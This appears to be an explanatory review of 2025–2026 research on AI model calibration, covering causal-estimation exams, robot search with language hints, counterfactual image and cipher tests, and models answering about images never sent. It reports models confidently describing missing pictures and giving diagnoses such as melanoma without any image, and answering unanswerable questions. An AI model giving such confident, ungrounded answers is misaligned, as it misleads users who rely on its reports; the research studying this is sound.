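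In one scene, farmers in a dry region receive a subsidy for irrigating their land. A farmer irrigates if the subsidy is large enough and the soil under the field lets water through. Irrigation increases erosion and permeable soil reduces it, but nobody has measured the soil. Farms that irrigate therefore have different soil from farms that don't, so comparing their erosion won't give the effect of irrigation. The model is asked which measured variables an analyst must leave out when estimating irrigation's average effect on erosion. The right answer is that the data don't determine this effect.

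A simplified version shows why. Suppose half the farms have permeable soil and irrigate whenever they get the subsidy, while the other half have impermeable soil and never irrigate. The subsidy goes to farms at random and affects erosion only through irrigation. If average erosion is 0.5 tons per hectare higher on subsidized farms, irrigation must add 1 ton per hectare on the permeable ones, because only half of the subsidized farms irrigated. But nobody observes irrigation on impermeable soil. If it would add 1 ton there too, the average effect over all farms is 1 ton, and if it would add 5 tons, the average is 3, but the data would be the same in both cases.

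Many scenes also contain measurement noise. The program hides some columns and replaces each with several noisy measurements of the same quantity. It leaves the true values in a small share of rows, from 15% at the mildest noise level to 4% at the most severe, so the model can learn how the measurements relate to the quantity. The noise makes an effect harder to calculate but doesn't change whether the effect is identifiable.

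The program chooses the rows with true values to cover the full range of each variable, which weakens the correlations between variables. When the outcome is one of the hidden columns, an analyst who estimates the effect from these rows alone will therefore get a figure too close to zero.

### Good estimates, poor decisions about abstaining

Leban and colleagues wrote a standard exam of 100 questions, with a mix of question types based on published research, and a hard exam of 200 questions with more noise and more difficult graphs. Each model took both exams three times. The models could write and run code but had no internet access.

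The table gives results for eight of the models. The error in an estimated effect is divided by one plus the size of the true effect, so a score of 0.1 on a true effect of 1 means the estimate was off by 0.2. The abstention columns give the share of questions on which the model correctly abstained, out of all those on which it abstained or should have.

| Model | Median error, standard exam | Median error, hard exam | Correct abstention, standard exam | Correct abstention, hard exam |
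|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.08 | 0.16 | 96% | 99% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 46% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 52% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.15 | 0.14 | 48% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.23 | 59% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 60% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 73% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.27 | 1.02 | 29% | 35% |

Noise made the estimates much less accurate. On the hard exam, the median error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 0.06 at the mildest noise level to 0.33 at the most severe. GPT-5.5's rose from 0.12 to 1.61. When the true effect is 1, an error of 1.61 means the estimate is off by more than 3.

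Models that made accurate estimates did not necessarily abstain when they should have. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, had the lowest median error on both exams, but on the standard exam it answered more than half of the questions that had no answer. Only Astra abstained reliably on both exams. The hard exam is the better measure of abstention because it had 56 questions that called for it. The standard exam had only 16, so a single question changes a model's score on them by about six percentage points.

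When Leban and colleagues asked the models to reconstruct the graph from the story, the models were exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts, so misreading the stories doesn't explain these errors. The models usually understood which quantities affected which, but still wrongly concluded that the data determined the effect.

The models made this mistake most often in scenes like the irrigation one, where the subsidy is an instrument, meaning that it affects the outcome only by changing whether people get a treatment. On the hard exam, the models got between 30% and 100% of these questions right, and only Astra reached 100%. On another type of graph where the effect is also not identifiable, ten of the twelve models were right more than 92% of the time.

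Instruments are a standard tool in economics, which may be why models use them so readily. The usual method divides one difference by another, as in the calculation that gave 1 ton for the permeable farms. The result applies to farms that respond to the subsidy. It equals the average over all farms only under a further assumption, such as irrigation having the same effect everywhere. An economist might accept that assumption and report a number, but the benchmark counts that answer as wrong. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from making an ordinary assumption without stating it.

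Models also abstained when they should have answered. A treatment's effect can still be estimated despite an unmeasured cause if the treatment works entirely through a measured intermediate step that the unmeasured cause doesn't directly affect. The average pass rate on the 30 hard-exam scenes with this structure was 41%, with Astra at 87% and Gemma at 4%. On the hard exam as a whole, GPT-5.5 wrongly abstained more often than it wrongly answered, so making it more cautious would not have fixed its judgment.

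Deciding whether to abstain is probably harder with real data, because an analyst has to judge whether an important cause is missing from the account. The program's stories mention every cause in the graph, including the unmeasured ones.

### Narrow intervals and misplaced ones

Every model did worst on questions that asked for a 95% interval around an effect. On both exams, the intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. About three quarters of the intervals that missed were in the right place but too narrow, and the rest were in the wrong place.

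Widening an interval is a reasonable fix when the model found a good estimate but made the interval too narrow. In that case the model left out some of the uncertainty, perhaps the error in reconstructing a hidden column from its noisy measurements. Widening is a poor fix when the interval is in the wrong place, as with the off-center parcel estimates.

Astra had the highest pass rate on the hard exam's right-or-wrong questions, but its intervals lowered it to fourth place overall because the interval score penalizes misses heavily.

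One scene shows how an interval can end up in the wrong place. Nearly all the cases with a low value of a background variable had received a treatment, and almost none with a high value had. With few similar treated and untreated cases to compare, the estimate depended on how the analyst extrapolated to cases missing from the data. The true effect was 0.42. Simple curves gave estimates of 0.34 to 0.41, a more flexible curve gave 0.11, and methods that first reconstructed the background variable gave 0.20 or 0.82.

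Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41 the first time it took the exam, 0.20 the second time and 0.82 the third. Its interval scores, adjusted for the size of the effect, were 0.18, 5.0 and 9.9, where lower is better. Six of the twelve models similarly did well on this question in one run and badly in another. An interval from 0.11 to 0.82 would have included the estimates from all these methods and scored 0.50, compared with Opus's average of about 5. Ordinary statistical intervals leave out uncertainty about the method. They measure only how much an estimate would vary with new data if the chosen method were right.

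Running the analysis several times would have revealed the problem in that scene, but it doesn't always help. In a scene on the hard exam, every model gave the same estimate on every run, and it was too small.

The exams contain too few interval questions to distinguish models with similar scores. Only 39 questions on the standard exam have numerical answers, and only some of those ask for an interval. A model's result on just one scene, the one with the background variable, could change its overall score by 0.04 to 0.10, while the five best average scores were within 0.083 of each other.

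The models produced these intervals by choosing statistical methods and running them as code, whereas the intervals in the previous section came mostly from what a model had learned in training. Only about 5% of all failures were failures to run code or submit an answer, so difficulty using the tools was not the main problem. But every model used the same basic setup, and an instruction to try several methods and report the spread might have produced wider intervals.

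### How a confident mistake resists correction

An overconfident estimate can do more damage when a system bases later estimates on it. *Language as a Sensor* (Naveen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that has to find an object after a person gives it a hint, such as "I left my backpack on the table". The robot's map of the room doesn't include the backpack. A model turns the hint into probabilities for where the backpack is, and the robot updates them with what its camera detects.

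Suppose two tables are 4 m apart. The backpack is on the second, but the model's estimate puts it on the first. Each camera reading puts the backpack 4 m from the first table, with an error of 1 m. The parcel formula gives the robot's estimate of this distance, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Initial belief | After one reading | After ten readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m ± 2 m | 3.2 m ± 0.9 m | 3.9 m ± 0.3 m |
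| 0 m ± 0.2 m | 0.15 m ± 0.2 m | 1.1 m ± 0.2 m |

Both initial beliefs are wrong by the same distance, but a single reading nearly corrects the cautious one. The overconfident one has a precision of 25, so it counts as much as 25 camera readings. After ten readings, its 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.5 m, although every reading was 4 m. The interval has also narrowed slightly, so the robot has become more certain of a wrong answer. If the initial belief had given the second table a probability of exactly zero, no number of readings could have raised it, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior.

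The experimenters tested this in scans of real rooms, removing the target object from the map so that they knew its true position. They compared three ways of using general-purpose models with a specialized model they had trained on such scenes. In one of the three, a language model listed the possible places and gave a position and a spread for each. Even when the experimenters told the model which piece of furniture the hint referred to, its squared errors averaged 24 times what its stated spread implied. In rooms that the specialized model hadn't trained on, the average was 57 times. A few extreme errors strongly influenced these averages. The specialized model's figures were 0.6 and 1.1, where 1 is ideal.

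Naveen and colleagues then combined each model's beliefs with the same recorded camera data from 54 robot runs. The camera detected the object in 44 of them. The table gives the average information gain, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the robot gave the true location to the probability a uniform guess would give it, so zero means no improvement on a uniform guess. The last column gives the average probability the robot gave the true location.

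| Source of the language estimate | Gain, object seen (44 runs) | Gain, object never seen (10 runs) | Probability on true location, object seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (camera only) | −0.60 | −5.20 | 0.6% |
| Language model, in one step | −6.22 | −1.15 | 9.5% |
| Language model, places then positions | −1.85 | −2.93 | 13.0% |
| Model that also views images, places then positions | −2.26 | −4.89 | 4.6% |
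| Specialized model | +3.77 | +1.65 | 22.3% |

When the camera saw the object, all three general-purpose methods had a lower information gain than the camera alone. A gain of −6.22 means that a method gave the true location about one five-hundredth of the probability that a uniform guess would. Naveen and colleagues conclude that the robot would have been better off ignoring the hint.

The rest of the table makes that conclusion less certain. In the same 44 runs, all three methods on average gave the true location a higher probability than the camera alone did. They also had a higher information gain in the runs where the camera never saw the object, though there were only ten of these. The two measures give different results because information gain is logarithmic and so penalizes a confident mistake very heavily, as the logarithmic score did for the parcels. The hints often helped a lot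 but sometimes misled the robot badly, so whether to use them depends on how much harm a confident mistake would do.

The specialized model did better than the camera alone on both measures, so hints are useful when their uncertainty is about right. Its training rewarded it partly for the probability it gave to the true position, and the general-purpose models had no comparable training. In three trials with a physical robot, the average gain was similar, at +4.34.

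The experiments may understate the harm from overconfidence. Naveen and colleagues fixed the robot's route in advance so that every method would get the same camera data. A robot that chose its own route might search only around the first table and never collect the evidence that would correct it.

### Distance from an exact posterior

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) uses 520 invented scenarios about financial markets. In each, the market is in one of three hidden states: favorable, weakening or in crisis. A written probability model generates the evidence, so Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior. The posterior shows how uncertain an ideal analyst would be, which the true state alone doesn't show.

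Dixon tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. In the prompt, Dixon gave the model the prior probabilities, the evidence and a description of each state, and told it to answer with a single letter. The probabilities the model assigned to the three letters served as its distribution over the hidden states.

*Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026), a companion paper, gives an example in which the prior was 50% favorable, 30% weakening and 20% crisis. Earnings were strong, credit and funding conditions were good and the economy was expanding, but market volatility was elevated. The exact posterior was 99.3% favorable and 0.7% weakening. GPT-4.1-mini's estimate was 35% favorable and 65% weakening.

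The distance between two such distributions P and Q can be measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

p and q are the probabilities of a state under P and Q, m is their average, and the sums run over the states. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. In the example, it is 0.29.

Dixon recalibrated the models' probabilities by fitting a formula that converts them into estimates of the exact posterior. In 100 scenarios held back for testing, the average divergence after recalibration was 0.039 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.037 for GPT-4o-mini. With natural logarithms, that is roughly the divergence between probabilities of 90% and 67% on a question with two possible answers. Dixon chose the example with a divergence of 0.29 for its large discrepancy, so it isn't a fair baseline for these averages.

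The spread of the distributions shows the change more clearly. Before recalibration, the spread of a model's probabilities had almost no correlation with the spread of the exact posterior (−0.001), but afterwards the correlation was 0.74. The raw probabilities were therefore a poor guide to how uncertain the model should have been, but they contained information that recalibration could recover.

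That recovery required hundreds of exact posteriors, and an evaluator rarely has even one outside a simulated world. For each model, Dixon fitted the formula to 240 scenarios with known exact posteriors, used 80 more for validation, and another 100 to set the size of the uncertainty regions around the recalibrated estimates. The regions were meant to contain the exact posterior 90% of the time, and did so in 94% and 90% of the test scenarios.

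The prompt in the example described the states in words, such as "generally low volatility" for the favorable one, but didn't say how likely each piece of evidence was in each state. The exact posteriors used those likelihoods, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't have calculated 99.3% from the prompt. Missing information therefore explains part of the gap between the model's estimate and the exact posterior, and a fairer test of the model's reasoning would have included the likelihoods.

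Recalibration can't recover distinctions missing from a model's output. Dixon found that a model gave almost identical probabilities for some scenarios with different exact posteriors, and no formula applied to those probabilities could tell the scenarios apart. The good average result doesn't rule out large errors in such cases.

The results also depended on the layout of the prompt. In a smaller test with 24 scenarios, estimates stayed within a preset margin after the prompt was reworded 94% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini and 100% for GPT-4o-mini. Placing the evidence before the state descriptions, without changing the content, lowered these figures to 71% and 81%. A formula fitted with one layout may therefore give poor estimates with another, even with the same model and evidence.

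## Tests where the evidence contradicts what is usual

The experimenter controls all the evidence in a simulated world, but few people ask a model about invented subsidies or market states. Researchers can keep some of that control with familiar subjects by changing one detail of an ordinary picture, such as by giving a rabbit four ears. An input edited so that the true answer differs from the usual one is called a counterfactual input. A model that answers "two ears" makes a prior-following error, because its answer fits most rabbits but not the one in the picture.

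The standard experiment asks the same question about the ordinary picture and the edited one. It needs both because accuracy on ordinary pictures can't show whether a model used them. Suppose a model counts correctly from the picture in a share q of cases and gives the usual number in the rest. Both methods give the right answer on an ordinary picture, so

accuracy on ordinary pictures = q + (1 − q) = 100%

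accuracy on edited pictures = q

A model that ignores the picture and gives the usual count scores 100% on ordinary pictures, as does a model that always counts correctly from the picture. Researchers can tell them apart only by using pictures edited to show an unusual count. Real models also miscount, so researchers record whether each wrong answer is the usual count or another number.

### Three-legged birds and four-eared rabbits

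In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models that take both pictures and text, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The pictures showed altered versions of well-known things, such as birds with three legs, Adidas shoes with four stripes and chessboards with a piece missing. All five models answered every question about the ordinary versions correctly. On the altered versions, their average accuracy was 17% overall and 2% for animal legs, and 76% of their answers would have been correct for the ordinary version.

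The 17% is an average over seven subjects, and the optical illusions raise it. Those questions had yes-or-no answers and included unaltered versions, so guessing would score about 50%, and the models scored 51%. Without the illusions, the average would be 11%. On the other hand, some of the pictures were probably hard for anyone. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, and counting the lines on a Go board is slow even when the board is normal.

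One of the seven subjects didn't depend on outside knowledge. The experimenters drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, then changed one cell and asked about it. Accuracy was 22%, and 56% of the wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern. A model can therefore form a misleading expectation from the rest of the picture as well as from its training.

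In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made it easier to tell a prior-following error from a miscount by using mostly small numbers, checking every picture by hand, and keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same within each of 554 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures. Sixteen models chose from four options, and their average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on edited ones, while people's fell from 98.9% to 97.5%. The human figures are based on the majority answers of 25 people who had passed a screening test, so a single person would probably score somewhat lower.

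The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the edited pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors matched the prior. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched it only a third of the time. The results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 show why the pairs are necessary. It had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited ones, well below the 64.6% of Gemma-4-31B, which anyone can download.

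Models gave the usual number more often when an edit removed parts (64% to 67% of the time) than when it added them (22% to 36%). Accuracy ranged from 20% for insects and similar animals to 82% for houses. This is consistent with the idea that a stronger prior causes more errors, since the number of legs varies much less among insects than the number of chimneys does among houses. But insect legs are also thin and hard to count.

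Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question barely changed the results. The models evidently recognized the parrot in the picture and gave the usual answer even without the word "parrot" in the question.

### Logos, household objects and brain scans

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PriVE-Bench, which goes beyond counting to cover five domains, and tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and six open models. The table shows averages over the eight models. Its last column is the share of failures on edited pictures in which the model gave the usual answer.

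| Domain | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, edited | Usual answer given, edited | Share of failures that follow the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object parts | 84% | 53% | 43% | 92% |
| Counting | 83% | 17% | 78% | 94% |
| Fashion logos and patterns | 66% | 30% | 68% | 97% |
| Common objects | 86% | 54% | 46% | 99% |
| Brain scans | 53% | 35% | 59% | 91% |

The last column overstates how often errors follow the prior, because the only wrong answer to a yes-or-no question here is the usual one. CounterCount's 77% is a fairer estimate. The prompts in PriVE-Bench also reminded the model of what is usual before asking about the picture, so the benchmark measures how models behave when deliberately pushed toward the usual answer.

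The scans test whether a model can detect a mismatch within an image, which is a narrower task than diagnosis. An MRI scanner can record the same slice of brain with different settings, which change how bright a tumor looks against the tissue around it. Sun and colleagues took two such images of one patient and pasted the tumor area from one into the other. Close examination should reveal that the tumor doesn't match its surroundings, but a model that relies on its prior will answer as if the whole scan used one setting. The models were right on only 53% of the unaltered scans, so many of them may have lacked the knowledge of MRI needed to recognize a mismatch. Their errors on the altered scans are therefore weak evidence that they relied on the prior instead of the visible evidence.

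### Charts redrawn with new numbers

In a chart, any new data is enough to create this conflict, even if the picture looks ordinary. In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 440 questions about published charts from three benchmarks. They had a model write code that reproduced each chart, redrew it with ten new sets of data, and calculated the new answers from the data. They also redrew each chart with its original data, to check that redrawing alone did no harm. The table gives the averages for nine commercial models. The last three columns cover only questions that a model had answered correctly on the original chart.

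| Benchmark | Original chart | Redrawn, same data | New data | New data: right | New data: different wrong answer | New data: old answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 92% | 92% | 89% | 93% | 7% | 0.5% |
| CharXiv | 59% | 65% | 62% | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| ChartMuseum | 57% | 57% | 45% | 58% | 33% | 9% |

The last three columns need careful interpretation, because a model that gets some charts right by luck will do worse on new versions of the charts it got right, even if it never relied on the originals. The CharXiv figures show this effect. The models missed 27% of the new versions of charts they had answered correctly, although the new data made the questions no harder overall. ChartMuseum gives better evidence of a real problem, because accuracy fell by 12 percentage points overall.

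Even there, only about a fifth of the failures repeated the old answer. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that watching television was still the longest-lasting activity after the chart's bars had changed, and its explanation fitted the original chart better than the new one. Jiang and colleagues consider this consistent with the model having memorized the chart, but they don't claim to have shown that it did. A model could also repeat an answer because the new chart looks similar or because there are few answers to choose from. Most failures were new mistakes, so trouble reading the chart probably matters more here than memory of it.

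### Where the usual answer appears inside a model

A vision-language model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. The model normally converts only the last layer's state into word probabilities. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) applied the same conversion to earlier layers in three open models to follow how the answer developed. Their pictures showed objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry, or at the wrong relative size, such as a fly bigger than a strawberry.

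They asked two kinds of question about each picture. For a picture of a blue strawberry, the correct answer to "What color is this strawberry?" is blue, and the correct answer to "What color are most strawberries?" is red. When LLaVA-Next was asked about most strawberries, the probability of "red" rose in its middle and later layers, but "blue" overtook it in the final ones. When it was asked about the pictured strawberry, "blue" was ahead by the middle layers, although "red" still rose slightly.

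The models therefore often relied on the picture even when they shouldn't have. They answered "this" questions about recolored objects correctly 82% to 84% of the time, almost as often as for ordinary pictures. Recoloring lowered their accuracy on "most" questions from 84–87% to 38–47%, because they reported the color in the picture. They made the opposite error when counting. A likely reason is that color gave them stronger evidence, since a blue strawberry is blue all over, while an extra leg takes up a small part of a picture. The results of Sun and colleagues fit this explanation. The same eight models were right on 54% of the edits to common objects, which include changed colors, but on only 17% of the counting edits. However, the two sets of pictures also differ in other ways.

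The layer readings also differ between models. On "most" questions about color, the leading answer switched between layers in 58% of cases for LLaVA-Next, 25% for Qwen2-VL and only 11% for Janus-Pro. So models do not always start with the usual answer and later override it with the one in the picture. An override that came too late or too weakly would produce a prior-following error, but that explanation of the counting failures is a conjecture.

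Readings of this kind show which answer an experimenter can extract at each layer. They don't show that the model's final answer depends on what she extracted. To test that, Golovanevsky and colleagues changed the hidden states directly. For each of several layers they calculated

steering vector = average of (state after the "this" question − state after the "most" question)

and added it to the hidden state while the model was answering. Among questions the models had originally got wrong, this changed 92.5% of color answers and 74.6% of size answers from the usual one to the one in the picture. Subtracting the vector, to restore the usual answer, worked about half the time for color and less often for size.

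This is causal evidence that changing the states in those layers can change the answer. It doesn't establish why the model went wrong, because a large enough change might produce the right answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

The evidence about causes is thinner for counting. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision components, and it got the leg-counting task right 95% of the time. The information was present at that stage, though a classifier trained for one task may find information that the rest of the model can't use. Alzahrani and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. In two small models, the parts to be counted received 35% and 20% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Artificially increasing that attention raised accuracy on edited pictures by only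 3.3 points across 14 models, even with the best of twelve settings chosen for each. Lack of attention seems to explain a small part of the errors, at least as far as this method can correct it.

### What raised accuracy, and by how much

Experimenters have also tried changes that need no access to the model's internals. The table gives their effect on accuracy for edited pictures.

| Change | Study and models | Effect on accuracy |
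|---|---|---|
| Remove the background | Vo and colleagues, 5 models | +21.1 points (17% to 38%) |
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | Alzahrani and colleagues, 16 models | +4.3 points |
| Warn that counts may be unrealistic | Alzahrani and colleagues, 16 models | +4.3 points |
| Let the model reason before answering | Alzahrani and colleagues, 4 models | +3.8 points |
| Let the model run code, crop and zoom | Vo and colleagues, o4-mini | +1.9 points |
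| Show the ordinary picture as well | Sun and colleagues, 8 models | +5.0 points on average (−8.0 to +11.4) |
| Provide a crop of the relevant area | Sun and colleagues, 8 models | −0.9 points on average (GPT-5: +4.5) |
| Provide an enlarged panel of the relevant area | Sun and colleagues, 8 models | −0.2 points on average (Claude Sonnet 4: +11.8) |

Removing the background had by far the largest effect, which suggests that recognizing a familiar scene triggers the usual answer. But removing it also changed the pictures in other ways and may simply have made the parts easier to find. Blurring is a cleaner test of the same idea but helped much less, perhaps because a sharp picture of a bird's leg still shows that the subject is a bird.

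The tools helped little when the model had to decide whether to use them. OpenAI's o4-mini used its tools on only 30% of the questions. Sun and colleagues removed that decision by preparing crops around the altered area themselves. A real system would have to find that area first, so it might gain less. With a crop, one model gave the usual answer less often but was also right less often, because more of its answers became vague or unclassifiable.

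Results on reasoning are harder to interpret. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as the model's reasoning got longer and then declined, and they concluded that overthinking reduces accuracy. However, models tend to reason longer about questions they find difficult, which would produce the same decline. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided this problem by switching reasoning on and off for the same pictures, and found that reasoning gave a modest gain. Their main results come from models with reasoning off, so they may slightly understate how well the same models do in normal use.

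Larger models aren't reliably better either. In CounterCount, accuracy on edited pictures rose with model size in most of the open model families, but Vo and colleagues had found that it fell with size in two earlier families. None of these changes brought the models close to human accuracy.

### Ciphers with unlikely messages

Text can produce the same conflict. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "the" into "gur". Anyone who knows the shift can recover the message exactly. The likelihood is then 1 for the true message and 0 for every other, so the prior should make no difference.

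McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were probable sentences, but only 13% when they were improbable strings of words. When GPT-4 had to reverse the order of a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it wasn't. In another task, it had to swap some words in a jumbled text that began "It few with it", and it changed "few" to "flew".

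McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the model's training to predict likely text. Relying on likely text can help a system that decodes imperfectly. A system that gets each letter right 98% of the time will decode a 40-letter message without any mistakes only 45% of the time, but it can use its knowledge of English to correct most of the mistakes in an ordinary sentence. In an unusual sentence, relying on likely text makes the system replace correct letters with wrong ones, and the output reads so naturally that a reader can't detect the errors from the text alone.

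Working step by step helps but doesn't remove the effect. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 decoded nothing correctly at most shifts with an ordinary prompt, but averaged 32% when the prompt led it through the steps. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show* (2024) repeated the cipher test with o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. o1's accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable. It did much better than GPT-4 at both ends, but a 45-point gap remained. Both models are old, so these results can't show how large the gap is in current ones.

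### Are edited pictures too rare to matter?

Four-eared rabbits are very rare, so a model that assumes two ears will almost always be right. With CounterCount's averages, if one picture in a hundred were an exception, overall accuracy would be 91.2% instead of 91.6%. As in the leg-count calculation, the usual answer can also be the best one when a picture is unclear.

That defense works only if the picture gives weak evidence. People counted correctly within 25 seconds in nearly all of CounterCount's edited pictures, so the evidence was strong for a human viewer. It may have been weaker for models with poorer vision, in which case falling back on the usual number was reasonable. But such a model should respond strongly to information about how common exceptions are. CounterCount warned models that some images had unrealistic counts, and accuracy rose by 4.3 points. The warning didn't give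 a percentage, so nobody can calculate the right response, but a gain this small suggests that the models weren't weighing their prior against the picture sensibly.

Exceptions are also probably more common in the pictures people ask about than in pictures in general. Someone who asks a model to count the bolts in a photo of a wheel may well suspect that one is missing, and models overlooked missing parts most often. None of these studies measured how often people ask such questions. The objection is weaker for charts and coded messages, because people normally read charts to get new data, and a message worth encoding may contain names or numbers that nobody could guess.

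### Wrong answers without a measured confidence

A model can be wrong without being overconfident. One model might match the average accuracy in CounterCount and always state 92% confidence. Like the system that always answered "four legs", it would look calibrated on ordinary pictures but be overconfident by about 42 points on edited ones. A second model might give the same answers but state 92% confidence on ordinary pictures and 50% on edited ones. Its users could then decide from its confidence which answers to check.

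None of the benchmarks described here had models state a probability, so they can't show which of these two models real systems resemble. The closest substitute is the share of PriVE-Bench answers that were neither right nor the usual answer, which includes noncommittal replies. This share was 1% to 8% on edited pictures, depending on the model, so the models rarely hedged. But yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions leave little room to express doubt.

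A model's effort on a question is another indirect sign. Vo and colleagues think overconfidence explains why o4-mini made limited use of tools and why o3 answered 36% of questions without any reasoning. A model might also skip these steps because its training discouraged long answers to questions that look easy. In the cipher tests, o1 wrote more reasoning for improbable messages than for probable ones, which suggests that its processing was sensitive to the difficulty even when its answer was wrong.

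With the paired design, an experimenter could run a simple, direct test by asking for a probability with every answer and comparing the probabilities for the two pictures in each pair. If a model gives the usual number for both, its confidence should still be lower for the edited picture, because it contains evidence against that answer.

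## Tests where the evidence is missing

When a model receives no picture, its posterior is the same as its learned prior because it has no evidence to update on, whereas an edited picture contains evidence against the usual answer. A calibrated system could still guess if its stated uncertainty were as wide as the prior. It could also abstain, or point out that the photo is missing, which would probably help the user most.

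### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to leading models from 2025 without any pictures. One question asked what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray. Others asked about license plates, birds, paintings and circuit diagrams. The researchers call an answer a mirage if it describes the nonexistent picture without expressing doubt. GPT-5 judged the answers, and on average the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Asked about a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro reported 98 people. Asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

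The rate depended heavily on the prompt's wording and the interface. Evaluators often tell models to base their statements on the visual evidence, and adding that instruction raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Models noticed the missing picture more often in the companies' own chat applications than through the programming interfaces used in the main experiment, but not when the message stated that it had one attachment. The 60% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what happens when an app user forgets to attach a photo.

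The test shows that a detailed, confident description is no evidence that the model used a picture. It doesn't measure how models behave when they do receive one.

### Imagined scans and serious diagnoses

In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, including a photo of a skin mole, a chest X-ray and a heart tracing. They asked each question 200 times and falsely stated in the prompt that an image was attached, which gave the model some reason to believe there was one. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common in total. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

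Because the model was given no image, the 200 answers are roughly a sample from its prior for that question. A prior weighted towards disease can be reasonable, because people who ask for a diagnosis are more likely to be ill than people in general. The problem is that each answer gave one diagnosis with no indication of uncertainty, as when a model states a single birthday without evidence for it.

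If the model had received a real scan, this prior would have mattered most when the scan was unclear, just as the parcel estimate stayed close to 2 kg when the photo was dark. The model might have diagnosed melanoma from a blurred picture of a harmless mole. But the experiment used no real images, so the size of this effect is unknown, and a clear image might override the prior completely.

### Benchmark scores without the images

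Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six image and video benchmarks, with and without the visual material. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without it, but those figures include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with options from A to E, GPT-5.1 scored 62% with images and 44% without them, or 71% as much. Random guessing among five options would score 20%. Counting only accuracy above that 20%, GPT-5.1 kept 57%.

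The loss also varied between models. The paper reports that, on every benchmark, each model's score without images was higher than the number of points it gained from receiving them. Its counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA don't fit this, because the model scored 32% without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points. These counts come from a later part of the study and may reflect a separate run.

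A high score without images doesn't mean that a model ignores the images it is given. Suppose a model can answer 44% of the questions from the text alone and another 18% only with the image. It would score 44% without images and 62% with them, whether it examined every image or looked only when the text left it unsure. Asadi and colleagues state that they don't claim models never use images. Their result is mainly evidence about the benchmarks, whose scores can't distinguish reading an image from guessing well.

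To make the benchmarks harder, the researchers removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, about three quarters of the total. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15%, slightly below random guessing.

That number exaggerates the weakness. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, so the filter removes many questions that require the image. It also keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image. If GPT-5.1 sometimes repeated its wrong answer after receiving the image, its score on these questions would fall below chance even if it read other images well.

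### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of its questions and answers, without the X-rays. On questions held back for testing, the model outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average and beat every leading image-reading model in the comparison.

The original language model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers. It more likely learned patterns in how the questions were written, such as which options tend to be correct. The radiologists presumably had no comparable practice with the question format. A higher score than doctors on this test therefore doesn't prove that an AI system reads X-rays better than they do.

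The result reveals a problem for calibration tests. A text-only model could be well calibrated on ReXVQA, because patterns in the benchmark's questions predict the answers, and then be badly overconfident on a hospital's questions, which lack those patterns. The result doesn't establish that commercial models got their scores from such patterns when they had the X-rays.

### Lower accuracy when told to guess

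In a further comparison, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 and better in five.

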